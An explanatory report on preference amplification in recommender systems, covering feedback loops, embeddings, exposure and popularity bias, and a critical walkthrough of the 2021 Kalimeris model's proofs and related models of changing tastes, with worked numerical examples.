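# Preference amplification in recommender systems

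## How a recommender learns from its own recommendations

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to look through. Video apps, shops, music services and social networks all use one. Most of these systems learn from what people do with earlier recommendations. When a user watches one video and skips another, the system adjusts its estimate of what the user likes and uses it to choose the next videos. The user's reactions to those videos lead to further adjustments, and researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

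Preference amplification is the narrowing of a user's interests toward recommended content through repeated rounds of recommendation and feedback. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) gave it that name in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. The same loop also makes a recommender useful. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) start with this benefit, that the system learns what people like and gives them more of it, but they worry that a slight preference for one kind of content could grow with each round.

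### Two rounds with one user

This example follows one user, Ruth, on an invented video app with four videos: a bread-baking lesson, a tour of the food stalls at a football ground, some football highlights and a chess lesson. The app stores each video as an item embedding, which is a list of numbers, and its estimate of Ruth's tastes as a user embedding of the same length. Each embedding here has two numbers, the first for cooking and the second for football. The chess lesson has a negative cooking number because people who like cooking videos on this app tend to skip chess. Ruth's embedding starts at (0.4, 0.2), which means a mild interest in cooking and a milder one in football.

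The app scores a video for Ruth by multiplying her list and the video's list number by number and adding up the results. This sum is called the dot product. The bread lesson, at (1, 0), scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4.

Two formulas turn scores into probabilities, and they answer different questions. The sigmoid gives the predicted chance that Ruth will like a video once she sees it:

predicted chance of liking = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

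A score of zero means 50%, and the bread lesson's 0.4 means 60%. The softmax gives the chance that the app shows her the video at all:

chance of being shown = e^(β × score) / (the sum of e^(β × score) over all videos)

The number β is the system sensitivity. When β is zero, the app is equally likely to show any video. As β grows, the app comes closer to always showing the top-scoring video, as an ordinary recommender does. In Ruth's app, β is 2.

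In round one the draw falls on the bread lesson and Ruth watches it to the end. The app records a 1 (a skip would be a 0) and updates its estimate of her:

new user embedding = old user embedding + (reaction − predicted chance of liking) × item embedding

The prediction was 0.60 and the reaction was 1, so her cooking number goes up by 0.40, to 0.80. In round two the app draws another bread lesson with the same embedding, and she watches that too. Her number rises to 1.11, a smaller step because the prediction was closer to her reaction. Kalimeris and colleagues use the same kind of update, averaged over everything the system might have shown.

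| Video | Item embedding | Score: start, round 1, round 2 | Chance of being shown: start, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread baking | (1, 0) | 0.40, 0.80, 1.11 | 37%, 53%, 63% |
| Stadium food | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30, 0.50, 0.66 | 30%, 29%, 26% |
| Football highlights | (0, 1) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 25%, 16%, 10% |
| Chess lesson | (−1, 0) | −0.40, −0.80, −1.11 | 8%, 2%, 1% |

Ruth has given no sign of disliking football, and the app still predicts a 55% chance that she would enjoy the highlights. But the chance that it shows them to her has dropped by more than half, because videos compete for the same slot and bread now scores higher. For chess, the prediction itself has fallen from 40% to 25%, although she has never seen a chess video. The app inferred this from which tastes tend to go together in other people.

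### Where the embeddings come from

In a real system nobody writes down "cooking" or "football". The classic way to get the numbers is matrix factorization, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain with film ratings. Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and most of the cells empty. The method searches for user and item embeddings whose dot products come close to the ratings in the filled cells, by making this sum as small as possible:

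sum over known ratings of [ (rating − user · item)² + λ × (‖user‖² + ‖item‖²) ]

The λ term penalizes large numbers to keep the embeddings from overfitting to a few ratings. The system can then use the embeddings to fill in any empty cell. Koren and colleagues describe embeddings of about 20 to 100 numbers each. When they factorized the Netflix ratings, one of the main dimensions ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, although no one had given the program these categories.

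Most people rate very little, so recommenders rely on implicit feedback such as clicks, purchases and watch time. This feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone. They noted that a viewer may be asleep in front of the set, and that someone who did not watch a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

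Their solution was to separate preference from confidence. Any show a household has watched gets a preference of 1 and a confidence weight of 1 + 40 × (number of full viewings), so a single complete viewing has a weight of 41. Any show the household hasn't watched gets a preference of 0 and a weight of 1. This is a sensible compromise, but it treats a show the household never came across as very faint evidence of dislike.

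Newer systems mostly replace the factorized table with neural networks but still compare two embeddings. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) says that large-scale retrieval widely uses "two-tower" models, in which one network encodes the user and another encodes the item. LinkedIn has fine-tuned a language model to produce both kinds of embedding for its feed. According to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, the feed's first stage cuts several million posts to 2,000 candidates within a few milliseconds. Not every current system computes a score like Ruth's, however. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) belongs to a family of generative recommenders that output codes for the next items directly.

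The speed of the feedback loop depends on how often the system updates the user embedding. The video recommender in *SocRipple* (2025) recomputes it daily. The one in *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) computes it on the spot as an average of the products a person has recently interacted with, giving the latest ones the most weight. Because this embedding is computed from recent behaviour, any influence recommendations had on that behaviour also affects the embedding.

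Ruth's app is less typical in using a softmax to draw recommendations at random. Production systems commonly take the top of the ranking, as the system in *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) does when it retrieves the items closest to the user. The softmax is partly a convenience for theorists, who can vary β from pure chance to strict ranking and see what changes.

### Why the record is not a neutral sample

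Suppose that Ruth's real tastes are steady, and she would finish 70% of bread videos and 70% of football videos. After two rounds, the app predicts 75% for bread. That is slightly too high, but the estimate will fall as the app shows her more bread videos and she skips some of them. The football estimate, 55%, is further off, and the app will correct it more slowly because it now shows her football only one time in ten. If β were very high, the app would show her no football for as long as its estimate for bread was higher, and the football estimate would stay at 55%.

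The loop corrects itself, but only about the items it shows. In their survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this exposure bias. Users see only part of the catalogue, so a missing reaction does not always mean a lack of interest. More broadly, they point out that behaviour logs are observational rather than experimental data. People also tend to click items near the top of a list, whether or not those items suit them best.

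Users also skew the data by choosing which items to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey in which Marlin and others compared ratings of randomly chosen items with ratings of items people had picked themselves. People tended to rate items they liked, and were more likely to rate very good or very bad ones. The missing ratings are therefore not a random sample.

Testing on the same records may not expose the problem. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that data gathered under one recommender favour other recommenders that resemble it. Its example is MovieLens, a film site whose public ratings researchers use constantly. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which uses patterns across many users' behaviour, so such methods will probably score better on its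 data than they should. In Ruth's case, a test on her viewing history would give a higher score to a system that predicted "bread".

### Three things that can narrow

Saying that a recommender "narrows" someone's tastes can refer to the system's estimate of the taste, the range of items it shows (the exposure), or the taste itself. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give each its own symbol, and so do Kalimeris and colleagues. The separation is useful because the three can change independently.

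Ruth likes football as much as ever but sees less of it, so her exposure has narrowed without any change in her taste. Chaney and colleagues study this case by simulating users whose tastes stay fixed and examining what happens to their behaviour.

The estimate can also sharpen while exposure barely changes, when the system hardly acts on it. If Ruth's app had a β of 0.2 instead of 2 and she watched the same two bread lessons, her embedding would still end up at (1.11, 0.2), but the app would show bread 30% of the time and chess 19%, which is close to an even split.

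Finally, tastes can narrow even without selective exposure. Jiang and colleagues consider users whose interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls a little with each skip. These users' interests drift to extremes even when the system recommends items at random, though slowly. In this model, the user's own psychology causes the drift, and the recommender affects how fast it happens. Tastes also change for unrelated reasons. Koren and colleagues give the example of a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later.

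These cases can look alike to the operator. If the log shows Ruth watching mostly bread videos, she may have lost interest in football, or the system may have stopped showing it to her. Chaney and colleagues centre their paper on the difficulty of telling which interactions reflect what users really want and which reflect what the system showed them. What a system recommends can also differ from what users watch. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, starts from the observation that automated audits which blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly extreme content, while records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes.

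Two popular terms fit this scheme if their meanings are narrowed somewhat. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010 for the personal world of information that algorithms assemble around each user, and warned that it would cut people off from opposing views. In work from 2009, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used "echo chamber" to describe how exposure to similar political opinions reinforces what a person already believes.

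This report follows Jiang and colleagues, who define "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" without reference to politics. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what the system shows, and an echo chamber forms when exposure reinforces a user's own likes and dislikes. By these definitions, Ruth is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber. Other writers use the terms differently. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024), for instance, follows a definition in which an echo chamber is a social structure that excludes and discredits outside voices, so the term describes communities rather than one person's tastes.

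### Hits, niches and users who become alike

A recommender can also narrow what people see without learning anything about them. For example, a recommender that simply ranks items by overall popularity represents every user identically and gives them all the same list, as Chaney and colleagues note. This narrows each user's exposure without amplifying anyone's particular preferences.

Personalized systems show a milder form of this, known as popularity bias. Chen and colleagues define it as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity would warrant. The bias reinforces itself because recommended items collect more reactions, which lead the system to recommend them again. New users are especially exposed to it when a system knows nothing about them yet. For example, the short-video system that averages recent interactions starts new users from an embedding built on popular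 products.

Preference amplification would have a different effect from popularity bias, which leads everyone to watch the same hits. If a million users each watched only videos about a separate hobby, every user's viewing would be narrow, but the catalogue as a whole would get even use. A measure of how concentrated a platform's total viewing is could therefore not show whether individual tastes had narrowed.

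Users can also become alike without converging on a few hits. In simulations by Chaney and colleagues, matrix factorization and a system based on item attributes made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorization spread consumption much less evenly across items. A single feedback loop can produce all of these effects. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a simulation in which repeated rounds of recommendation strengthened popularity bias, shifted users' recorded profiles and made groups of users more alike. The bias grew faster for women, who were the smaller group in the data.

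Ruth's app is centralized, meaning a single operator holds everyone's reactions, computes all the embeddings and decides what each person sees. Because it had other people's histories, the app could lower its estimate of her interest in chess without showing her any. The first models of the loop assumed this kind of system. Kalimeris and colleagues simplify it further, to one system and one user, where the item embeddings are fixed and only the user's can change.

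## The 2021 matrix factorization model and its proof

Kalimeris and colleagues ask whether the loop between one user and one recommender ever settles at a user embedding that further feedback would leave unchanged. They prove that only the all-zero embedding meets this condition, and that any other starting point moves away from it. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but it relies on a strong assumption about how people react to what they see.

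### One round of the model

A round works as it did in Ruth's app. Write u for the user embedding, x for an item embedding, s for the item's score, σ(s) for the predicted chance of liking and f(x) for the chance of being shown. The model adds a true chance of liking, π(x), which the system cannot observe. After each reaction the system adjusts u by one step of gradient descent, which moves the embedding in the direction that makes the reaction less surprising. The average update, over every item the system might show and both reactions the user might have, is

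new u = old u + η × sum over all items of [ f(x) × (π(x) − σ(s)) × x ]

Here η is the learning rate, which was 1 for Ruth. The middle term is the gap between the true and the predicted chance of liking. If the gap is zero for every item, the embedding stops moving. The long-run behavior therefore depends on the model's assumptions about π.

### The drift function and the γ-sensitive user

The authors assume that people reinforce their own opinions a little, so that they come to like an item more if its score is positive and less if its score is negative. They express this with a drift function:

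r(z) = K × z × e^(−z²), with K ≈ 2.33

The constant K only scales the curve so that its highest value is 1. Drift is zero at a score of zero, peaks at a score of about 0.71, and falls to 0.09 at a score of 2. Negative scores give the mirror image. The paper's explanation for the decline is that someone with a firm opinion of an item is unlikely to change it much.

A γ-sensitive user is one whose true chance of liking every item, at every moment, satisfies

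π(x) − σ(s) = γ × α × r(s)

The user sensitivity γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for a positive score and σ(s) for a negative one, which is the furthest the probability can move before reaching 1 or 0, so π always stays within that range. At γ = 0.5, the true and predicted probabilities never differ by more than about 17 percentage points.

Suppose Ruth is such a user, with γ = 0.5. At the start, her app predicts a 60% chance that she will like the bread lesson, so the rule sets her true chance at 76%. The predicted and true chances are 55% and 65% for football highlights, and 40% and 24% for chess. After she has watched two bread lessons, the app's prediction for chess has fallen to 25%, and the rule lowers her true chance of liking chess to 15%, although she has never seen a chess video.

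### A catalogue of two items

The simplest example has one dimension and two items, +1 and −1. The user embedding is then a single number, which is also the score of the item +1. Here it starts at 0.3, with γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. The figures below are calculated from the model's equations and do not appear in the paper.

| Updates | Embedding | Predicted chance of liking +1 | True chance of liking +1 | Chance of being shown +1 (β = 1) |
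|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 57% | 71% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 77% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 65% | 82% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 68% | 84% | 82% |

The user keeps liking +1 more than the system predicted. When the system raises its estimate, the rule also raises the true chance, so the estimate stays too low. All three things that can narrow do so together.

The growth soon slows. The embedding reaches 2 after a little over 50 updates, but the next update adds only about 0.005, and getting from 2 to 3 takes roughly 7,800 more. Growth need not slow so early with a larger catalogue, which can contain items with moderate scores, for which drift is still strong.

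Changing β would change the last column of the table but not the embedding, because showing either item pushes the embedding up by the same average amount. The user likes the +1 item more often than predicted and the −1 item less often than predicted. In this example, the estimate and the taste therefore become more extreme just as fast under random recommendations as under strict ranking.

These are averages, and a single reaction can move the embedding in the opposite direction. At an embedding of 0.30, the user has a 29% chance of skipping +1 (or of liking −1, if the system shows that instead). Either reaction would take the embedding to −0.27.

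### Why zero is the only fixed point

A fixed point is a user embedding at which the average update is zero. It is stable if an embedding that starts close to it stays close, and attracting if an embedding that starts close converges to it. A fixed point with both properties is asymptotically stable. Kalimeris and colleagues treat asymptotic stability as the ideal because it would make the system's long-run behaviour easy to predict.

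The paper claims in Lemma 1 that zero is the only fixed point if the items span the space, that is, if no direction is at right angles to every item. A real catalogue should easily meet this condition, since it has thousands of varied items and only a few dozen dimensions.

The proof starts by putting the γ-sensitive user into the update. Every term then contains the item's score s, multiplied by several quantities that are all positive: the chance of being shown, γ, α, K and e^(−s²). Call their product w(x). The update becomes

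new u = old u + η × sum of [ w(x) × s × x ]

At a fixed point the sum must be zero. Take its dot product with u. Since u · x is just s again, this gives

sum of [ w(x) × s² ] = 0

No term in this sum can be negative, so each must be zero. Since every w(x) is positive, every score must then be zero, which means u is orthogonal to every item. If the items span the space, u must be 0.

If the items do not span the space, other fixed points exist. Each one gives every item a score of zero, so the system recommends at random, just as it does when u is zero.

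The model's only fixed point describes a user about whom the system has no information and who likes each item exactly half the time. Facebook, where three of the paper's four authors worked, published a plain-language summary that leaves out this case and states that no fixed point exists.

### Why the norm rises at every update

Lemma 2 concerns the embedding norm, the length of u. If the items span the space and u does not start at zero, the norm rises at every update. Squaring the length of the new embedding shows why:

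‖new u‖² = ‖old u‖² + 2η × sum of [ w(x) × s² ] + η² × ‖sum of [ w(x) × s × x ]‖²

The middle term is positive by the argument just given, and the last term cannot be negative, so the new embedding is longer than the old one. An embedding that starts near zero therefore never returns to zero, so zero, the only fixed point, is not asymptotically stable. The paper proves the lemma by a longer route, rotating the coordinates at each step. It mixes up the rotations of two successive steps, but this does not affect the result because rotations do not change lengths.

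The proof uses few details of the model. The only property of the drift function it needs is that the gap between true and predicted liking has the same sign as the score. The softmax could be replaced by any rule that gives every item some chance of being shown. The norm would rise even if β were zero and the system ignored its own estimates when choosing what to show. Lemma 2 is thus a result about users whose tastes always exceed the system's estimate, and it does not require selective exposure.

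### Rising is not the same as growing without limit

With a constant learning rate, the norm grows without bound. This requires proof because a quantity can keep increasing and still stay below an upper bound. If the norm had such a bound, each update would add at least some fixed positive amount at every norm between the starting value and the bound, so enough updates would make the norm exceed it.

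Kalimeris and colleagues state that their results hold for any choice of learning rates. This is true of Lemma 2, where the result is only that the norm rises. The further claim that it grows without limit can fail if the learning rates shrink fast enough. Suppose the learning rate in the two-item example starts at 1 and halves after each update, so that the rates (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) sum to 2. An update at a rate of 1 can add at most 0.174 in this example, so the embedding can rise by at most 0.35 in total. It starts at 0.30 and therefore never passes 0.65. In general, if the learning rates have a finite sum, the embedding can travel only a finite distance. Rates that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, so they slow the growth without capping it.

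Even unlimited growth can be very slow. In the two-item example with a constant rate, the embedding eventually grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of updates. After a million updates, it would be about 3.7.

### Does every score grow?

In Lemma 3, Kalimeris and colleagues claim that if a catalogue's items are decorrelated, every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero at each update. Decorrelated here means that XXᵀ = I, where X is the matrix whose columns are the item embeddings and I is the identity matrix. This is stronger than showing that an embedding gets longer, because a longer embedding does not necessarily move every item's score further from zero. They present the lemma as a formal proof that scores are amplified, and they connect it with echo chambers.

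The last step of the proof wrongly treats XᵀX as the identity, whereas the condition concerns XXᵀ. XXᵀ has one row for each dimension, and it equals the identity when the catalogue as a whole is spread evenly in all directions. XᵀX has one row for each item and contains the dot products between items. It equals the identity only if every item has length 1 and is at right angles to every other item. A 15-dimensional space can hold at most 15 such items, and the paper describes a recommender with far more items than dimensions.

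A small example shows that the claim itself also fails. It has three items in two dimensions, each of length √(2/3), pointing at 90°, 210° and 330°, which satisfy XXᵀ = I. The user embedding has length 2 and points at 5°, with β = 2, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. The model's equations give the following result for a single update.

| Item | Chance of being shown | Score before | Score after |
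|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 8.4% | 0.142 | 0.130 |
| 210° | 0.3% | −1.480 | −1.499 |
| 330° | 91.3% | 1.338 | 1.369 |

The first item's score falls, although the user likes this item more than the system predicts. The system shows the third item 91% of the time, and each good reaction to it turns the embedding toward 330° and away from 90°. If the updates continue, the first item's score drops below zero within 20 rounds, so the part of the claim about signs also fails. The system's score for this item and the user's preference for it both start slightly positive and end slightly negative.

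A weaker claim does hold when XXᵀ = I. The sum of the squared scores then equals the squared norm, so Lemma 2 implies that it rises. In this example it goes from 4.00 to 4.14. Scores grow on the whole, but a weak taste can shrink as a strong one grows. Kalimeris and colleagues also report that the average size of the scores increases in their simulations, which is compatible with some scores falling.

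Lemma 3 is correct when the number of items equals the number of dimensions. All the items are then at right angles to each other, so a user's reaction to one gives no information about the others. Kalimeris and colleagues criticize the earlier model by Jiang and colleagues for this same feature, because collaborative filtering works by carrying information from one item to another. Their own method of decorrelating a catalogue cannot produce this case either. It first subtracts the average item, so the embeddings add up to zero, and embeddings that add up to zero can span the space only if there are more items than dimensions.

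### What ordinary shrinkage does to the result

The update in the paper has no equivalent of the λ term that Koren and colleagues use in their matrix factorization formula to penalize large numbers. Engineers routinely include this penalty when building such systems, and also call it weight decay because it shrinks each embedding a little at every training step. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering* that good performance typically requires careful tuning of weight decay, whichever loss function the system uses.

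Adding the penalty to the two-item example changes the outcome. Loveland and colleagues write the penalty as λ/2 times the squared length, so at a learning rate of 1 each update also subtracts λ × u. (Koren and colleagues' formula omits the 1/2, so the same λ would subtract twice as much.) γ stays at 0.5 and β at 1. The results below, like the others for this example, are calculated from the model's equations.

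| Shrinkage strength λ | Embedding settles at | Chance of being shown the liked item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never settles | approaches 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.70 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% |

Close to zero, drift adds about 58% to the embedding at each update (γ × K × ½ = 0.58). If shrinkage removes more than that, the embedding returns to zero and no longer represents the user's taste. With any weaker shrinkage, the embedding moves away from zero and settles where drift and shrinkage balance. This equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so even a small amount of shrinkage overturns the paper's central result in this example.

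The limit also applies to larger catalogues. The average push from drift is at most 0.35 × γ × the length of the longest item vector, while the pull of shrinkage grows in proportion to the embedding's norm. The norm must therefore stop growing eventually, although this argument does not prove that the embedding converges to a single point.

Shrinkage stops the growth, but the recommendations still narrow. At a strength of 0.1, a user who starts at 0.30 goes from seeing the liked item 65% of the time to seeing it 89% of the time. A user who starts at 0.01, with almost no preference, also ends up at 89%. The system still underestimates how much this user likes the item, predicting a 74% chance of liking it when the true chance is 85%. Facebook warns in its summary that a slight preference can lead to more and more recommendations of one kind, and that warning still holds in this example, even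 though the theorem no longer applies.

Kalimeris and colleagues treat fixed points and echo chambers as separate concepts, but they also argue that an asymptotically stable fixed point would rule echo chambers out, and they take its absence as a hint that echo chambers form. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of systems whose predictions influence what they predict, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) instead compare a stable point to an echo chamber. At a stable point, a model looks optimal on the data that its own use produces, much as people in an echo chamber hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The two-item example with shrinkage fits Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's view better, because the loop settles at a point where the user sees one item nearly nine times out of ten.

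The theory behind that survey also helps explain why shrinkage has this effect. In a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied a model that an operator repeatedly retrains on data the model has influenced. One procedure they analysed, repeated gradient descent, has the same form as the update used here. They proved that retraining to the best fit each time converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The data's sensitivity to changes in the model must also be below the ratio of that minimum curvature to the smoothness constant. Repeated gradient descent has a similar guarantee with a stricter limit on sensitivity.

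Kalimeris and colleagues observe that matrix factorization systems do not meet these requirements. Their own loss fails because its curvature along an item depends on σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)), which is 0.25 at a score of zero, 0.10 at a score of 2 and under 0.01 at a score of 5, so it has no positive lower bound. A shrinkage penalty adds the missing curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest a quadratic penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

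A system that fails the conditions can still converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, states only that repeated retraining has no guarantee of convergence if any of the three conditions is missing. The example with a strength of 0.1 settles even though the theorem cannot apply to it. The theorem allows only one fixed point, and the example has three, at 1.05, 0 and −1.05.

Loveland and colleagues trained recommenders on four standard datasets and found that stronger weight decay, a form of shrinkage, improved results for popular items but worsened them for unpopular ones. They traced this to the lengths of the item embeddings, which came to reflect popularity. They did not study feedback loops, but their finding suggests that using stronger weight decay to limit preference amplification could make popularity bias worse.

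### A taste that always exceeds the estimate

The paper describes drift as someone reading an article, enjoying it and wanting more like it. The equation instead sets the user's true taste at a fixed distance beyond the system's current estimate. It contains no record of what the user has seen, and it applies to every item in the catalogue, including those the system has never shown.

The user therefore has no memory. If the operator of Ruth's app reset her embedding to zero, her true chance of liking any video would immediately become 50% under this rule, whatever she had watched before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a response stateless, meaning that the same model always produces the same data. They defend it as a useful simplification, and it may be reasonable for loan applicants who adjust to a published scoring rule. It is less plausible for tastes, which presumably outlast a change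 in the software.

The definition also assumes more than its wording suggests. Kalimeris and colleagues introduce it as a bound on how far a user's taste can differ from the system's prediction, but the formula is an equation. If it were only a bound, the taste could be less extreme than the prediction, which would reverse the sign of the gap, and the proofs of Lemmas 1 and 2 would fail.

Suppose that the user in the two-item example has a fixed taste, with a 70% chance of liking +1 and a 30% chance of liking −1. The embedding again rises from 0.30, but it stops at 0.85, where the prediction matches the user's taste. By then, the probability that the system shows +1 has risen from 65% to 84% (with β = 1), close to the 82% for the γ-sensitive user after three updates. An operator who looked only at what the system showed could easily mistake one user for the other, even though only the γ-sensitive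 user's taste has changed.

Recommendations might also influence a taste only up to a point, a case between a fixed taste and one that always exceeds the estimate. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example with a biased coin. The chance of heads is 50%, plus a fixed lean, plus a fraction of whatever lean the model predicts. Suppose the coin represents a user whose fixed lean is 20 points and the fraction is one fifth. Without the influence of predictions, this user would like an item 70% of the time. A model that starts with no prediction and retrains repeatedly estimates the lean at 20 points, then 24, then 24.8, and settles at 25. The user ends up liking the item 75% of the time. The predictions account for only 5 points of the final lean, and the other 20 are the user's own.

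Two of the 2021 paper's authors later adopted an anchor of this kind in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), which gives each user a lasting inherent profile. At each step the current profile moves toward the item the user has just chosen, and the inherent profile pulls it back. The paper proves that a stationary profile exists and is unique if the item embeddings are short enough. In its experiments with film ratings, the simulated profiles always converged to the stationary profile, but the paper leaves open when convergence is guaranteed in general. A model in which people are drawn toward what they consume can therefore settle at a resting point if it also includes something for them to return to.

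The precedent for the drift function points in the same direction. Kalimeris and colleagues note that models of political opinion have used similar functions and cite Sabin-Miller and Abrams (2020), *When Pull Turns to Shove*. In that model, a person's reaction depends on the distance between a message and the person's own view:

reaction = distance × (1 − distance² / d²)

Messages closer than d attract, and messages further away repel. The curve rises and then falls, much like the drift function, but it measures disagreement, whereas the score measures agreement. The model has stable fixed points. In one example, everyone hears the same mildly conservative message, and most people end up holding exactly that view. Sabin-Miller and Abrams also consider perfect targeting, in which each person hears only what they already believe and nobody's opinion changes. In the 2021 model, by contrast,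 tastes become more extreme because the system has correctly identified which way they lean.

The proof assumes that people become keener on whatever a system identifies as their taste, so it cannot count as evidence that they do. The assumption may well be true of some people, at least for a while.

### The questions the authors left open

Kalimeris and colleagues end with three questions, including the practical one of whether steps to limit amplification reduce engagement. They had only preliminary evidence, from a trial on Facebook, that such steps need not reduce it.

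Another question is how fast the norm grows and how that rate depends on the system's settings. In the two-item example, the norm grows as the square root of a logarithm, but that example leaves out much of what makes the general question hard. With more items, β affects the speed because it determines how often the system shows the moderately scored items to which this user reacts most strongly.

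The proof of Lemma 2 already shows that a broad class of users has no asymptotically stable fixed point. The class consists of every user who likes all positively scored items more than the system predicts and all negatively scored items less, by any margin. For other users, the outcome can depend on the recommender's settings. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses another model with a softmax, in which one parameter sets how strongly the system exploits what it has learned. When exploitation is weak enough, users' preferences have a single equilibrium, and in one example three starting points all lead to it. When exploitation is strong, preferences shift toward the item the system recommends most aggressively.

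## Other mathematical models of changing tastes

The 2021 theorem relies on the assumption that people's liking is always stronger than the system estimates. Other researchers have assumed instead that clicking on an item increases interest in it, that seeing an item shifts tastes toward it, or that repetition reduces enjoyment. Whether tastes narrow depends largely on which assumption is used. The recommender's design affects where tastes end up in some models, but only how fast they get there in others.

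### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang and colleagues model each user as having a separate interest level for every item. A large positive level means strong interest, and a large negative one means strong dislike. A reaction to one item doesn't change the user's interest in the others, so Ruth could become obsessed with bread lessons without becoming more interested in cake.

The authors ask what happens to the interest in a single item that the system goes on showing forever. They define two outcomes:

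- Under weak degeneracy, interest at some time moves further from its starting level than any limit one could name, but it may come back in between.
- Under strong degeneracy, interest passes every such limit and eventually stays beyond it.

Their Theorem 1 states that weak degeneracy is certain if there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling, and if these chances vary continuously. An interest level that moves up or down on a fair coin toss meets this condition. So does one that always tends back to its starting point, if normally distributed noise is added at every step, because a long enough run of noise in one direction will carry it past any limit. Neither example involves reinforcement, so weak degeneracy is poor evidence of it.

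Theorem 2 adds two conditions: no step can exceed some maximum size, and interest must, on average, rise by at least a fixed amount once it is high enough and fall by at least a fixed amount once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, which is strong degeneracy. This result does require reinforcement.

A simpler version without chance shows how much depends on the rule. Each time the system shows the item, interest changes as follows:

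new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 0.3 grows by 10% per showing and passes 35 after 50 showings. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, the same interest settles at 2, even though the recommender does the same thing in both cases. The interest settles at −b/k whenever k lies between −2 and 0.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues try to base such models on experimental psychology. They object that unlimited interest in one kind of content is not a plausible prediction. Jiang and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, because they also hold if interest lies within a bounded range, where degeneracy means approaching the edge of the range. In their simulation, an interest of 5 already means a 99% chance of a click, so "infinite" interest amounts to a near-certain click. But near-certain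 clicks are hard to believe too, and Curmei and colleagues doubt that any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time would match real behaviour.

### How the recommender changes the speed

If a user's interests reinforce themselves, a system that knows them exactly and always shows the top items should make them degenerate fastest. Jiang and colleagues derive this by assuming that, given enough time, the items in which the user's interest grows fastest will rise to the top of the user's preferences (the "surfacing assumption"). From then on, showing the top items means showing those items.

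They tested this on a simulated user and a catalogue of 100 items. At each step the system showed the user five items. A click added δ to the user's interest in an item, and a skip subtracted δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They ran the simulation for 5,000 steps and averaged the results of 30 runs. They measured speed as the distance between the user's current and original interests, divided by the number of steps.

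| Recommender | How it picks the five items | Speed rank |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Largest δ | 1 (fastest) |
| Oracle | Highest true interest | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from past clicks and takes the highest | 3 |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Shows new items first, then those with the best click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | 4 |
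| Random | By chance | 5 (slowest) |

Under every system except Random, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. Interests changed more slowly under Random partly because it shows each item only about once in 20 steps. This limits the change in interest in an item to about 2.5 over the run, compared with up to 50 for an item shown at every step.

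Roughly half of the items in this simulation have a negative δ. A click on one of these items lowers interest and a skip raises it, as in boredom, so interest tends back toward zero. These items soon rank below the items in which interest keeps growing. The paper cites Theorem 2 and states that interest in every item goes to infinity, but that cannot be right for the items with negative δ, because they don't meet the theorem's condition.

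Random exploration, which engineers often add to keep recommendations varied, sped up degeneration up to a point, but adding more slowed it down. The plain Oracle can stay with the five items that the user liked most at the start, even if interest in other items would grow faster. Adding random noise to its ranking sped up degeneration because some of those faster-growing items reached the top by chance.

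A larger catalogue made the two oracles faster because it contains more items with a large δ, but it slowed the other three, which spread their recommendations over more items. With 10,000 items and five slots, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show every item once.

The paper's preferred remedy is to keep adding items to the catalogue and to explore continuously. If new items arrive fast enough, the system can limit how often it shows each one and stop before interest has moved far. The paper argues that the catalogue must grow at least in proportion to time. With slower growth, the average number of showings per item rises without limit, so the system cannot keep every item under a fixed cap.

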